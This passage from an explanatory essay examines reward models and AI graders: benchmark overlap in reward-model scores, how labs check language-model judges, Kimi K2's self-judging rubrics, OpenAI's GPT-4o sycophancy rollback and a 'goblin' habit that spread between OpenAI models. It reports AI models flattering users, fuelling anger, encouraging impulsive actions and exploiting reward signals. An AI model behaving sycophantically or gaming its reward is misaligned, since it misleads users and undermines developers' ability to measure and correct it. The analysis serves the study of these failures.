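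### Benchmarks that may share labels with the training data

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averages 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Some of these benchmarks are connected to the training data. RMB, for example, uses preference labels based on GPT-4's ratings, with human verification, and Skywork's annotators included GPT-4o. A reward model could score well on RMB by learning the preferences of OpenAI's models, much as in preference leakage.

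This can't explain most of the gain. On PPE Correctness, where one response is verifiably right, the new model scored 83.4 and the earlier one 64.4, an improvement of 19 points compared with 16 on RMB. The researchers also removed training examples that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, and stricter checks later found no further overlap. Such filters can still miss paraphrased benchmark questions.

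A high benchmark score is also an unreliable guide to how a reward model performs in training. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning and tested it on four sets of open-ended tasks. Its average score was 33.2 before this training. Using an older Skywork reward model of the same size lowered the score to 31.6, while using the new one raised it to 40.9. Yet the older model scored 93.1 on RewardBench, only about 3 points less than the new one. The experiment is good evidence that the new labels made a better reward model. However, language models also grade at least some of these tasks, and the final scores don't show whether longer training would have led to over-optimisation.

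The choice of base model still mattered after training on 26 million comparisons. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3, which was 6.5 points lower than the one built on Llama 3.1 8B with the same data.

### How laboratories check their graders

Developers also use AI judges to decide whether a finished model is safe. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes language models that grade whether an answer violates the company's policies. In October 2025, OpenAI published results for an update meant to help ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. The published safety evaluations again used language models as graders.

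Consulting experts can improve the standard that graders apply, but the number consulted doesn't show how often a grader agrees with them. OpenAI published its grader's agreement with experts for GDPval. A grader that misses certain kinds of bad response can distort a comparison between two versions of a model. Suppose 10 per cent of the old version's responses are bad and the grader catches nine out of ten of them. Only 5 per cent of the new version's responses are bad, but they are subtler and the grader catches half. The measured rate of bad responses would fall from 9 to 2.5 per cent, a 72 per cent reduction, when the true reduction is 50 per cent. Experts have to grade responses from both versions to rule this out.

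*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a grader that the developers keep updating during training. The grader is K2 itself, which uses written rubrics to compare pairs of its own responses to tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. The team first used public and in-house preference data to teach K2 to judge. During training, they also improve its judging using its latest attempts at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding.

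This gives the judge new outside information about the current policy's outputs, which most self-rewarding experiments lacked. The team expects the better judgement to carry over to subjective tasks. That is plausible for skills such as spotting a faulty argument, but software tests can't measure whether a story is moving. The report's description of the method gives no figure for the judge's agreement with people on subjective tasks.

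The rubrics can also introduce errors. To prevent reward hacking, they forbid a response to open with praise for the user or to explain why it is a good answer. They also discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward clear, decisive answers. The K2 team acknowledges that this may make the model overstate its certainty. Because this error comes from the rubrics themselves, a judge that applied them more faithfully would make it worse.

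The human evidence in the report concerns the finished model. In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. These votes measure what users like, which an expert would not always approve of.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had encountered this problem a few months earlier. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version the next day.

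OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

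This could happen even if the main signal stays just as accurate. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 20 per cent, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer wins whenever the weight exceeds a third.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. But none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI weighed these results against a few testers' impressions and decided to launch.

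The user trial was a weak check on the new reward signal because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a model trained to please them will become more flattering, which makes it worse but helps it do well in such a trial. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the testers were applying OpenAI's own written standard for the model's behaviour.

OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and may block a launch because of testers' concerns, even if the measured results look good. Its explanation of the cause is an early assessment. The company did not publish an experiment that removed the user ratings and kept the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain.

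### A quirk that spread between models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a smaller fault through several models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" in its answers 175 per cent more often. With GPT-5.4, the company found that two-thirds of the mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5 per cent of all responses. The word was therefore nearly 80 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

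The reward signal for the Nerdy personality was supposed to encourage playful language. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problems. These mentions also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where they rose by nearly the same proportion during training.

OpenAI thinks reusing outputs reinforced the habit. Training rewarded answers that used the word, the model wrote more of them, and some of its answers became examples for further training. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

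This is real-world evidence that a judge's systematic error can persist after the judge is removed. But OpenAI did not publish a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from reused outputs. The company removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Goblins are also unusually easy to find because one can search for the word, while a word search would not find answers that overlook a harmful combination of drugs.
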